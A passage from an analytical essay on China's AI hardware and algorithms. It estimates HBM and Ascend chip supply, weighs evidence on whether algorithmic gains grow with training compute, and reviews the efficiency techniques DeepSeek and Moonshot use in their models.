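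CXMT could also move wafers from ordinary memory to HBM. Wang and colleagues expect it to process about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, so using half of them for HBM would increase HBM production almost sixfold. Together with the better yield, that could be enough for about 8 million H100-equivalents a year. Making that many would require about 30 million logic dies, which might take all of SMIC's advanced capacity. CXMT would first have to install equipment to convert its production lines, and its customers would get less ordinary memory during a severe worldwide shortage.

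Recent history suggests that such changes take more than a year. DigiTimes' *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that CXMT had delivered samples of HBM3, the version before HBM3E, and planned to mass-produce it in 2026. But CXMT was still struggling to make it reliably by June, according to Wang and colleagues. In October, Reuters reported that CXMT would start limited production of HBM3E within two months. With Epoch AI's five-month lag, the first chips would appear around the middle of 2027. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gives 2027 as a possible date for mass production, so a large effect on shipped chips seems unlikely before late 2027 or 2028.

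Chinese factories could add computing power much faster with foreign memory, because buying finished stacks skips most of the manufacturing time. The 7 million Samsung stacks that China bought in a month were enough for 875,000 910Cs, or about 665,000 H100-equivalents. A similar purchase today could increase China's stock of computing power by about a fifth, probably within months if Huawei already had the logic dies. Huawei may have some, because Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make more dies in 2025 than Huawei could pair with memory.

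Smugglers would struggle to supply that much now, because all three leading HBM makers are short of supply and, Reuters reports, HBM can cost several times the normal price through unofficial channels. According to Wang and colleagues, some still gets through because companies in third countries ship partly assembled modules, and Chinese firms recover the memory from them. Epoch AI also considers an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028. That would cost more than $40 billion and raise Huawei's output to about 11 million H100-equivalents, 11% of Nvidia's. The US relaxing its HBM controls would be a more plausible route. China asked for this in trade talks in 2025, but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

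Huawei can also get around the HBM shortage by making more 950PRs. These chips already make up half of its 2026 production, use no HBM, and do arithmetic as fast as the 950DT. HBM therefore limits Huawei's output, measured in H100-equivalents, less than these forecasts suggest. But the 950PR reads its memory at less than half the speed of an H100. Patel and colleagues consider this kind of memory unsuitable for modern reinforcement learning or for serving large numbers of users, and Huawei's published plans don't include it in later chips.

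A lithography advance would take longest. China's toolmakers produce about five of the immersion DUV machines SMIC needs each year, while ASML produces 130, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). SMIC has been testing a Chinese machine since September 2025, and preparing the new machines for production lines could take many more months. Slashdot's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* cites a forecast by the AI Futures Project that China will not make these machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. China also has an EUV prototype. Beijing wants it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. Better lithography would make each chip faster, but it would do little to raise output while memory is the scarcest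 part.

Huawei hopes to get around its lithography problem by stacking two layers of logic, starting with phone chips. The first Ascend chip with stacked logic is due in 2030. Stacking increases losses from defects because both layers have to work. In Epoch AI's example, about half of the stacks made from two phone-sized dies would be usable, compared with only about 1% of those made from two 800-square-millimetre dies.

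### Training on Chinese chips

More Ascends would improve China's best models only if developers could train on them, which DeepSeek has struggled to do. It tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Its later model, V4, runs on Ascend chips and was reportedly trained partly on them. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, points out that this training may have come after the main run, in stages closer to inference.

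In a leaked transcript, Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips were equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Cunningham finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference, where he estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of about three 950DTs. For large training runs, he puts the ratio at eight or ten to one, because training needs more arithmetic and the chips must constantly exchange updates. Counting Ascends in H100-equivalents therefore overstates how much they add to training, even before accounting for HBM shortages.

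Meituan has shown that a large training run is possible on Chinese hardware. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic chips without ever having to return to an earlier saved version. The parameter count makes the run sound bigger than it was, because the model uses only about 48 billion parameters for each token. With 35 trillion tokens of training text, the standard approximation gives

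*6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP*

or about two and a half times Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1.

Meituan did not name the chip, but said it had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800. Cunningham infers that it was Huawei's older 910B or something similar, and estimates that the run took about 33 days at 30% utilisation. He considers Meituan's account feasible and consistent, though Meituan has not published the run's duration, utilisation or failure rate. LongCat performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the frontier.

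A model stronger than Kimi K3 would need many more chips or much more time. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could do a training run the size of K3's in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending mostly on failures and utilisation. The same number of GB300s might need five days. A model with the 800 billion active parameters that Liang attributed to the largest models would take almost eight times as much compute as K3 on the same amount of text. Training it would take slightly more than a year on 50,000 950DTs, or about three months on 200,000 if the larger cluster ran equally well. By Epoch AI's estimate, 200,000 chips is more than 60% of Huawei's 2026 production of the 950DT.

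Cunningham notes that the final run may also account for only a fifth or less of the computing that goes into a model, so the developer would need a large cluster for many months of experiments beforehand. Other Chinese chips could run some of those experiments. Cambricon, the largest of Huawei's domestic rivals in Cunningham's figures, shipped about 142,000 chips in 2025. But the rivals' chips use different software and networks from Huawei's, so a developer could not simply add them to the Ascend cluster for the final run. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training.

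## Whether algorithmic gains grow with the scale of computing

Better methods enlarge a capability jump only if they save more compute in large runs than in small ones. A method that saves two-thirds of the compute in a small run may save nine-tenths of it in a large run, or it may save none.

### Constant, rising and shrinking gains

Studies of algorithmic progress usually describe a new method by a single number, its compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use a function instead. If an old method needs compute *C* to reach some level of performance, the new method reaches the same level with

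*C ÷ f(C)*

so *f(C)* is the gain at that scale. A developer that applies the new method to actual training compute *P* gets the performance that the old method would have reached with effective compute *E*, where

*E = P × f(E)*

Suppose the developer can do a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of Meituan's, and its methods cut the compute needed at that scale by a factor of three. Its effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. New chips then allow a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

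If the gain is constant, the methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three at every scale. Effective compute then rises to 3 × 10²⁶, exactly ten times its earlier level.

A gain may instead rise as a power of compute, *f(C) = k × C^b*. Solving for effective compute gives

*E = (k × P)^(1 ÷ (1 − b))*

If *b* is 0.28, as Gundlach and colleagues' measurements of two real designs imply, using ten times as many chips multiplies effective compute by about 24. At that larger scale, the methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of 7.3.

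The gain can also shrink, for example because the developer tuned its methods on small runs. If the saving falls from a factor of three to 1.5, effective compute rises only fivefold. A developer that notices the problem before it uses the new chips for a large run can limit the loss by going back to the old method, which still gives it 10²⁶, or 3.3 times its earlier effective compute.

| Gain | Saving at 10²⁵ FLOP | Saving at 10²⁶ FLOP | Effective compute at 10²⁶ FLOP | Rise in effective compute |
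|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3 | 3 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 10-fold |
| Rising | 3 | 7.3 | 7.3 × 10²⁶ | 24-fold |
| Shrinking | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 5-fold |

Ten times the chips would have given the developer ten times the effective compute even with the old method. Only the further 2.4-fold increase is an overhang beyond the chips themselves, because it comes from methods that the developer already had but could not fully use.

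Even then, the delivery may not move the restricted developer forward by more months of frontier progress than it would if the algorithmic gain were constant. If the leading labs have used the same method all along, each tenfold rise in their compute has also raised their effective compute 24-fold, so the developer advances by the same number of months. It would gain extra months only if it had a method that improves with scale and that the leading labs lack.

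### Transformers against an older design

Gundlach and colleagues studied where the measured progress in training language models came from. They began with ablations, in which they swapped one part of a model for an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same performance. The model had only 3.6 million parameters and was a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models.

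Most of the changes made little difference. A newer activation function (the simple formula applied to each number inside the network) cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order cut it by a factor of 1.44. Moving the step that keeps numbers in a stable range cut it by a factor of 1.87. Replacing an older optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights) with the standard one cut it by a factor of 1.67.

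The savings also overlapped. Four changes made since the first transformers were predicted to save a combined factor of 3.55, but the measured saving was 1.33. At this tiny scale, the modern transformer saved a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. Multiplying the separate gains had predicted 21.7. The total was still below 100 after adding published estimates for better data, better tokenisation and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token.

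The team then trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a curve to each design. They subtracted 1.9 from the model's error, their estimate of the part that no model can remove, and found that the remainder fell as

*remaining error = A × C^(−α)*

The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match the LSTM's error, a transformer's compute needs to grow only as the LSTM's compute to the power 0.067 ÷ 0.093, or 0.72. The gain therefore grows as compute to the power 0.28, the figure used above. The gap widened from 7.9-fold to 29-fold in the experiments, and the fitted curves give a gap of about 77-fold for the compute budgets of 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer.

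The four later changes, by contrast, raised the transformer's exponent only from 0.089 to 0.093. With exponents that close, ten times the chips would give only about eleven times the effective compute. Ordinary refinements of this kind therefore give nearly the same gain at any scale.

Gundlach and colleagues found a second scale-dependent gain by calculation. A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained a model called Chinchilla, showed that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. The old rule wastes a larger share of compute as training runs get bigger. Gundlach and colleagues' formula implies that switching to the Chinchilla rule cuts the compute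 needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023, and by a factor of more than 40 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

Later researchers traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of the models in the original study. A lab that can run only small experiments could make a similar mistake in a rule of its own and not find out until its first large training run. The Chinchilla rule has been public since 2022, so no lab could gain a later advantage from knowing it.

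Extrapolating to 2023 computing budgets, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain to the move from LSTMs to transformers, a 3.7-fold gain to the Chinchilla correction and a 2.6-fold gain to everything else. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, they compare them by their logarithms, and the first two, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same innovations would have produced only about a 20-fold gain.

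By the standard approximation, the largest transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation assumes that the curves hold over a further 65,000-fold increase in compute. Meituan's run was nearly 800 times larger than the endpoint of that extrapolation. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860, even when the curve still passes through the experimental results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. LSTMs may also have performed worse because researchers have spent years learning how to tune large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs.

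Anson Ho, a lead author of the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, calls this "heroically extrapolating" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He still thinks the results give meaningful support to the idea that algorithmic gains depend on scale. The evidence that gains grow with scale is stronger than the evidence for how much they grow, because the two exponents differ clearly within the measured range and the scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in all the sensitivity tests.

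Estimates of efficiency growth also depend heavily on the reference method. If developers train mixture-of-experts transformers with ever more compute, the models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs. It doesn't grow at all relative to ordinary transformers, because Gundlach and colleagues treat the mixture-of-experts gain as a constant factor of two. Since Chinese and American labs all use transformers, the largest recorded scale-dependent gain explains a lot about the past decade but very little about how far a Chinese lab would catch up with an American one.

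### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho and colleagues' halving time of about eight months implies that better algorithms had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute between 2014 and 2023. They called this a naive extrapolation, and no pair of models in their data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold. They also warned that the figure ignores how algorithmic gains depend on scale, and that recent innovations might bring little or no benefit in training runs much smaller than today's.

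Their data could not settle the question. The formula they preferred treats progress as a steady improvement over time, the same for small and large runs, but versions in which newer methods also scale better fitted the data about equally well. Their formula also lowers a transformer's error by a fixed proportion, which makes the estimated compute saving nearly constant whether or not the true saving grows with scale. Their estimates that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.6 at 10²² FLOP and 7.2 at 10²⁵ therefore do not necessarily contradict Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 352.

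Gundlach and colleagues calculate a remaining 6.5-fold difference between 3,360 and 22,000 and suggest that better data or many small innovations might account for it. Their figure of 3,360 covers 2012 to 2023, two years more than the 22,000 figure, so the real difference is probably larger.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, compares algorithmic gains with and without growth in compute. It uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, in which efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew. If runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, with nearly all of that gain coming from the transformer. The compute needed for a given performance would have halved about every 13 months instead of every seven.

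Scale can't explain all the progress, though. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model trained with about the same amount of compute. The newer model does far better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of two to five each year, even without growth in training compute. Ho also points out that AI capabilities had recently improved over a year in which training compute hardly grew, and thinks better data is the more likely reason. A restricted developer can make gains like these while its chips are still scarce, so its capabilities will jump less when it gets new ones.

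### Improvements that fade in larger runs

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sort innovations into two groups. Compute-independent ones help at every scale, while compute-dependent ones do little or even harm in small runs and pay off in large ones. From published results they estimate these gains:

| Innovation | Estimated gain in training | Group |
|---|---|---|
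| Transformer | 20–50× | dependent |
| Mixture of experts | 7–11× | dependent |
| Sparse attention, which relates each word to only some of the earlier ones | 4.8–7× | dependent |
| Rotary encoding of word order | 1.7× | independent |
| Layer normalisation, which keeps numbers in a stable range | 1.67× | independent |

The largest algorithmic gains all depend on compute. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that export controls may slow these gains, which are the most valuable, but can't stop progress because the smaller improvements work at any scale of computing.

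They tested part of this by training models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Sparse attention roughly doubled the compute needed in the smaller model (a gain of 0.52, where 1 means no change) and increased it only slightly in the larger (0.96). The gain from multi-query attention, which saves memory when a model writes its answers, rose from 0.67 to 0.93. Neither method beat the baseline at either size, so the experiment shows that their disadvantage shrank with scale, but not whether they would bring a large benefit in bigger models.

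The supposedly independent improvements gave smaller gains in the larger model, which was trained with about 2.2 times as much compute. The gain from rotary encoding fell from 1.87 to 1.35, and the gain from layer normalisation fell from 1.84 to 1.42. Together with a faster way of computing attention, they reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.48 in the smaller model and 1.80 in the larger. On these numbers, a developer would have to use 4.3 times as much actual compute to get 2.2 times as much effective compute.

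Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and all the runs stopped at 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of a full training run for the larger model. Stopping that early would overstate the value of methods that mainly speed up learning at the start. Gundlach and colleagues found almost no change with scale for a similar set of improvements in even smaller models. Together, the two studies suggest that ordinary refinements either keep their value in larger runs or lose some of it, and neither result suggests a large overhang.

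Filtering training text is a better-documented case of a gain that shrinks with scale. Developers usually filter web text heavily, and one well-known open dataset keeps only about 1% of what its makers started with. For *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens of raw web text and made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text as often as it helped.

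A model with 15 million parameters did worst on raw text, and seemed likely to keep doing worse on it than on most of the filtered versions however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more, given enough training, did better on raw text than on any of the five filtered versions. Large models also learned something from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled at random. Presumably large models have enough capacity, which small ones lack, to separate junk from useful text and benefit from the extra material.

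Raw text produces better results than filtered text only when a model is large and has trained on its data for a long time, so the amount of compute at which filtering stops helping depends on how much text is available. For a collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that no filtering could become the best choice at about 10³⁰ FLOP, 100,000 times the compute of Meituan's run. A Chinese lab that gained ten times the chips could keep filtering its data but might have to filter less strictly.

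*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) reported that, for models that match images with text, keeping the best 10–20% of the data worked best with little compute, but the advantage faded as compute grew and the models saw the same examples repeatedly. It recommended adjusting the filter to the size of the run, which is an easy correction.

Most of the recent gains in small runs may nevertheless have come from data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined seven years' worth of public training recipes with seven years' worth of public datasets. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from 2019 data to 2025 data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while the newer model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Using both together reduced it only about 15-fold (1.57-fold a year for six years), far less than the 44-fold that multiplying them would suggest.

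Both numbers could be very different in a frontier run. Patel and Han expect better data to matter less in large models, for much the same reason as Mohri and colleagues. They also think newer designs are valuable mainly because they make large runs possible, since older designs become unstable or run out of memory as models and clusters grow. A change that prevents such failures may save no computing in a small test, but the saving in a large run has no upper limit, because the old method fails there no matter how much computing is used.

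Mixture-of-experts models may be the most important current example of an algorithmic gain that grows with compute. Forethought cites one study that puts their advantage over ordinary transformers at sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and another that puts it at 20-fold at only 10²⁰, with the advantage growing with compute in both. The estimates differ widely, but either would make Gundlach and colleagues' constant factor of two too low. DeepSeek, Moonshot and many American labs already build such models. If the gain does rise with scale, extra chips would help a Chinese lab more than its small runs suggest, but only through a technique its competitors already use.

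### Reinforcement learning

All these studies concern the main training run, while many of the largest recent improvements came from reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, made the first large study of how its methods scale. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and fitted its success rate *R* to an S-shaped curve:

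*R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)*

*R₀* is the success rate at the start, and *A* is the ceiling the method would approach with unlimited compute. *C_mid* is the compute needed for half the total improvement, and *B* sets how steeply the success rate rises. A method with a low *C_mid* improves quickly and looks good in a short test, even if its ceiling is low.

Khatri and colleagues found several such cases, in which the method that did better with little compute did worse with a lot. Many popular adjustments changed only how fast performance rose with compute, but a few raised its ceiling. For example, doing the calculations in the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Where one method's ceiling is below another's, *f(C)* eventually has no value, because no amount of compute lets the weaker method catch up. A lab using a low-ceiling method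 would see little improvement from ten times as many chips until it changed the method.

Some of the methods that held up best came from MiniMax, a Chinese lab short of chips. It had identified the problem with the last layer and proposed the 32-bit fix. Its formula for turning rewards into changes in the weights also reached a much higher ceiling than the common alternative. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, adopted both the fix and the formula. A shortage of chips evidently didn't prevent MiniMax from finding methods that work at larger scale. But MiniMax had published them, so any American lab could use them.

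It is unclear whether reinforcement learning as a whole becomes more valuable with scale. Forethought thinks it probably does, because a model has to solve some problems by itself before a developer can reward it for doing so, and small models seem to stop improving much earlier than large ones. Forethought acknowledges that nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute. Such a measurement would also have to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of the training that comes before it.

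### Methods in reserve and methods not yet found

These findings support two opposite expectations about a restricted state. It may already have methods that reach their full value only in larger runs, so new chips would bring more progress than one would expect from their number. Or it may never have found such methods, because finding them takes large experiments, and it would then have to use its first new chips for research.

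Gundlach and colleagues lean towards the second expectation. If an innovation looks modest or even harmful at small scale, a lab without much compute will probably reject it. The opposite error is common too. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A lab that can't run the larger test will keep some of these.

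*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), by contrast, concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because their existing hardware is probably sufficient. It lists 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3 and estimates how much computing went into the experiments in the papers that introduced them. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and so would a limit on total operations equal to the number used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model.

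The transformer is his most telling example. Its inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight chips, using about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that it already reduced the computing needed by a factor of 20 or more in those experiments. An innovation can therefore gain enormously from scale and still work well enough at small scale for its inventors to notice.

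But Barnett's figures cover only successful, published experiments. They leave out failed attempts and much of the later testing that showed an idea still worked in large models, which a lab short of chips would struggle to do. They also leave out reinforcement learning and everything that closed American labs keep secret. The number of operations used for a new innovation is also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s.

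Large Chinese labs could still manage that. DeepSeek reportedly has the equivalent of about 20,000 H-series chips. At 30% utilisation and about 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, the speed Barnett uses for an H100, that stock could perform 10²⁴ operations in roughly two days. Khatri and colleagues' whole study took more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. If each GB200 is counted as a B200, DeepSeek's stock could do the same amount of computing in about two days. The study still used roughly nine times as much computing as DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, so learning which methods scale can take far more computing than using one of them. A smaller lab, or one whose chips are busy serving customers, would find it much harder.

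Labs can also save compute by using smaller runs to predict the results of larger ones. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and the second half followed the prediction closely. Such predictions work well for stable methods when compute doubles. They are much less reliable for a tenfold increase, and they don't rule out failures that appear only in very large clusters.

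A restricted state therefore probably has the well-known scale-dependent methods. Transformers, the Chinchilla rule and mixture-of-experts designs are all published, and it already uses them. Extra chips would let it benefit from these methods as fully as the leading labs do, which would help it catch up with those labs but not overtake them. However, it may well lack the unpublished methods that closed labs have tested in their largest runs.

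Forethought argues that methods whose advantage grows with scale become easier to find as experiments get larger. It suggests that even a badly built transformer might beat an LSTM a hundredfold at today's scale. A lab with new chips could therefore rediscover some of its rivals' methods fairly quickly, but it would have to run the experiments first, and the benefit would appear only after the first model it trained on the new cluster.

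## Whether methods built for scarce chips work on large clusters

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on Nvidia's H800, whose chip-to-chip links are less than half as fast as the H100's. A method that makes up for slow links may help little on chips with fast links, while a method that reduces the arithmetic should help on any chip. Chinese labs have developed both kinds and tried several of them in much larger models, but they have published very little about how these methods work on much larger clusters.

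### Four training runs

DeepSeek disclosed the most about V3. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the main training run took 2.66 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or just under two months. Extending the model to longer texts and post-training took another 0.12 million chip-hours. The well-known $5.6 million cost assumes a rent of $2 per chip-hour and excludes all earlier experiments.

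| Model | Released | Parameters (used per token) | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 35 trillion (assumed) | about 2.4 × 10²⁵ |

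The first three compute figures use the standard approximation. The last is an estimate by Cunningham, who assumed that Moonshot used as much text as Meituan did for LongCat. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists batch sizes and learning rates but not the number of chips. Moonshot's announcement of K3, Kimi (2026), doesn't give the number of chips or tokens.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces a large part of each layer with many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. V3 uses 8 of 256 experts for each token, and K3 uses 16 of 896. This mainly reduces arithmetic. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that training V3 takes 250 billion operations per token, compared with 394 billion for a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, both of which use all their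 parameters for every token. These figures only count operations per token, so they are not compute-equivalent gains. The models also differ in training data and quality.

The method reduces arithmetic but needs more memory and network capacity, because the chips have to store all the experts and pass tokens between them. Fast links therefore make it more useful. Zhao and colleagues calculated that a V3-like model could generate a theoretical maximum of 67 tokens a second for one user over the network in DeepSeek's H800 cluster, and about 1,200 in a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200s. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 closely linked chips, which is easier for a lab that can buy such racks.

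Moonshot had to replace DeepSeek's published method for balancing experts in Kimi K3, which has 3.5 times as many experts as DeepSeek's V3. If a router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others stop learning, and the chips that hold the busy experts delay all the rest. For V3, DeepSeek corrected the router by a small fixed amount after every step. With nearly 900 experts, a fixed correction is either too large or too slow, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a close reading of Moonshot's technical report. Moonshot instead calculated the size of each correction from the latest batch of text. With more experts, it also had to limit the numbers inside them, which could otherwise grow out of control.

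### Attention over long texts

To write each new token, a transformer compares it with all the earlier ones, so it keeps a set of numbers for each earlier token in memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses these numbers, by up to 93.3% according to Zuo and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues report that V3 needs 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. A conversation of 128,000 tokens therefore takes up 9 gigabytes in V3, while in Llama it would take up 66, most of an H100's memory. The method saves both memory and bandwidth, and even a chip with more memory can serve several times as many long conversations with it.

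DeepSeek's V4 reduces the number of comparisons, which compression alone doesn't do. In about half of its layers, it merges the stored numbers of every four tokens into one entry and compares a new token with only the 1,024 most relevant entries. In the other layers, it merges the numbers of every 128 tokens. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the memory for stored numbers that the previous model, V3.2, needs.

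Moonshot chose a different design for 69 of K3's 93 layers. Each of these layers has 96 attention heads, which work in parallel. Each head keeps a table of 128 by 128 numbers and updates it with every token, so the table stays the same size however long the text becomes. The other 24 layers use DeepSeek's compressed memory. codepointer calculates that this mixture can reduce memory use by a factor of at most 3.9 compared with using DeepSeek's method in every layer. The mixture uses more memory when the text is shorter than about 2,900 tokens.

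These savings depend on text length, so they should persist on better chips. They are largest in inference and in reinforcement learning on long tasks, and much smaller early in the main training run, which DeepSeek began with passages of only 4,000 tokens.

Some design choices give up quality to save computing. K2 has 64 attention heads, half as many as V3. *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025) notes that doubling them would have lowered the model's error by only 0.5–1.2% but required 83% more operations for a text of 128,000 tokens. Moonshot raised the number to 96 in K3, after reducing the computing that most of the layers need. A lab with plenty of inference chips could add more heads.

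### Training with fewer bits

DeepSeek was the first to show that 8-bit training works for a very large model. An 8-bit number takes half the memory of a 16-bit one and half the time to send between chips, and an H800 can multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast. All the recent Nvidia chips that China might import support 8-bit arithmetic, so the method remains useful.

V3's training speed suggests that 8-bit arithmetic sped up its calculations by well under a factor of two. The disclosed chip-hours imply about 340 trillion operations a second per chip under the standard approximation, or 390 trillion using Zhao and colleagues' figure of 250 billion operations per token. That is 17–20% of the H800's rated 8-bit speed, or 35–39% of its 16-bit speed. A well-tuned 16-bit run can reach a similar speed. Slow links probably account for some of the lost performance, as do the parts of the model that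 DeepSeek kept at higher precision.

Both V4 and K3 store their experts' weights in 4 bits, a format the labs introduced only after the main training run. The 4-bit format mainly saves memory. DeepSeek notes that current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, though future hardware could be a third more efficient. To use the full 4-bit speed of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in training, a lab would have to multiply pairs of 4-bit numbers and keep the run stable. A Chinese lab that received B300s would therefore probably start with its existing 8-bit methods and get only about a third of the speed that 4-bit training would offer.

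### Hiding slow communication

Chips running a mixture-of-experts model spend a lot of time sending tokens to the experts and back. For V3, DeepSeek wrote a schedule called DualPipe, which processes two batches together so that chips can send data for one while computing on the other. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), this requires using part of each chip to manage the traffic and keeping two copies of the model's parameters in memory. Researchers later found that DualPipe did not need to feed batches in from both ends, the feature it was named for.

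With perfect overlap, the schedule saves

*speed-up = (calculation time + communication time) ÷ the longer of the two*

Suppose a training step on H800s takes 10 seconds of calculation and 10 of communication. A schedule that runs both at the same time cuts the step from 20 seconds to 10, doubling the speed. The H100's links are 2.25 times as fast, so communication would take 4.4 seconds there and the schedule would make the run only 1.44 times as fast. A lab that already uses the schedule would gain almost nothing from the faster links, because it has worked around the limit on link speed and its steps would take 10 seconds on either chip. An outsider who expected it to gain as much as a lab without such a schedule would overestimate the effect of new chips.

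DeepSeek says that for V4, each gigabyte per second of link speed is enough to hide communication behind 6.1 trillion operations per second of computation. At that ratio, an H200 running at its full 8-bit speed would need about 320 gigabytes per second. The links inside an H200 server carry about 450 in each direction, compared with 200 for the H800, but the network between DeepSeek's H800 servers carried only 50. Scheduling would therefore still be useful wherever traffic leaves the server, even on chips with no export restrictions.

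V4 has a finer schedule, in which chips start calculating for one group of experts while tokens are still travelling to the next. DeepSeek measured speedups of 1.5 to 1.73 times over good software without this schedule, and up to 1.96 times for work such as generating reinforcement learning attempts. It tested the schedule on Nvidia and Huawei chips. However, these results are for inference, and DeepSeek's worked comparison used the smaller V4-Flash.

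V3 also restricted how many servers could process each token, which limited traffic on the slow network. DeepSeek removed that restriction in V4 and redesigned how it divides work among chips. Such a restriction is easy to drop, but the software built around it takes more effort to change.

### Muon

The usual optimiser, AdamW, adjusts each weight according to its own gradient history. Muon adjusts a whole matrix of weights together and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. The model then learns more from each token, so training needs less computation and less text.

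Moonshot first tested Muon at scale on Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and 5.7 trillion tokens of training text. Pandaily's *Kimi Open Source Moonlight* reports that it performed better than comparable models with fewer operations, though the article gives the three figures above as ten times too large. In larger models, Muon could make the scores used to compare tokens grow out of control. Moonshot added a step that scales these scores back, and *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that K2 then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden rise in error. DeepSeek adopted Muon for most of V4 and avoided the problem by normalising the numbers used to calculate the scores.

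Muon is awkward to run on many chips because it needs the whole matrix. Labs usually save memory by dividing each matrix among chips, but DeepSeek had to assign whole matrices to individual chips, which uses up to 10% more memory. For the parts of V4 outside the experts, DeepSeek also limits how many chips share the Muon calculation, and extra groups of chips beyond that limit repeat it. On a larger cluster, this repetition would take up a larger share of each chip's time, although it is probably small compared with the rest of the run.

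### Which methods carry over

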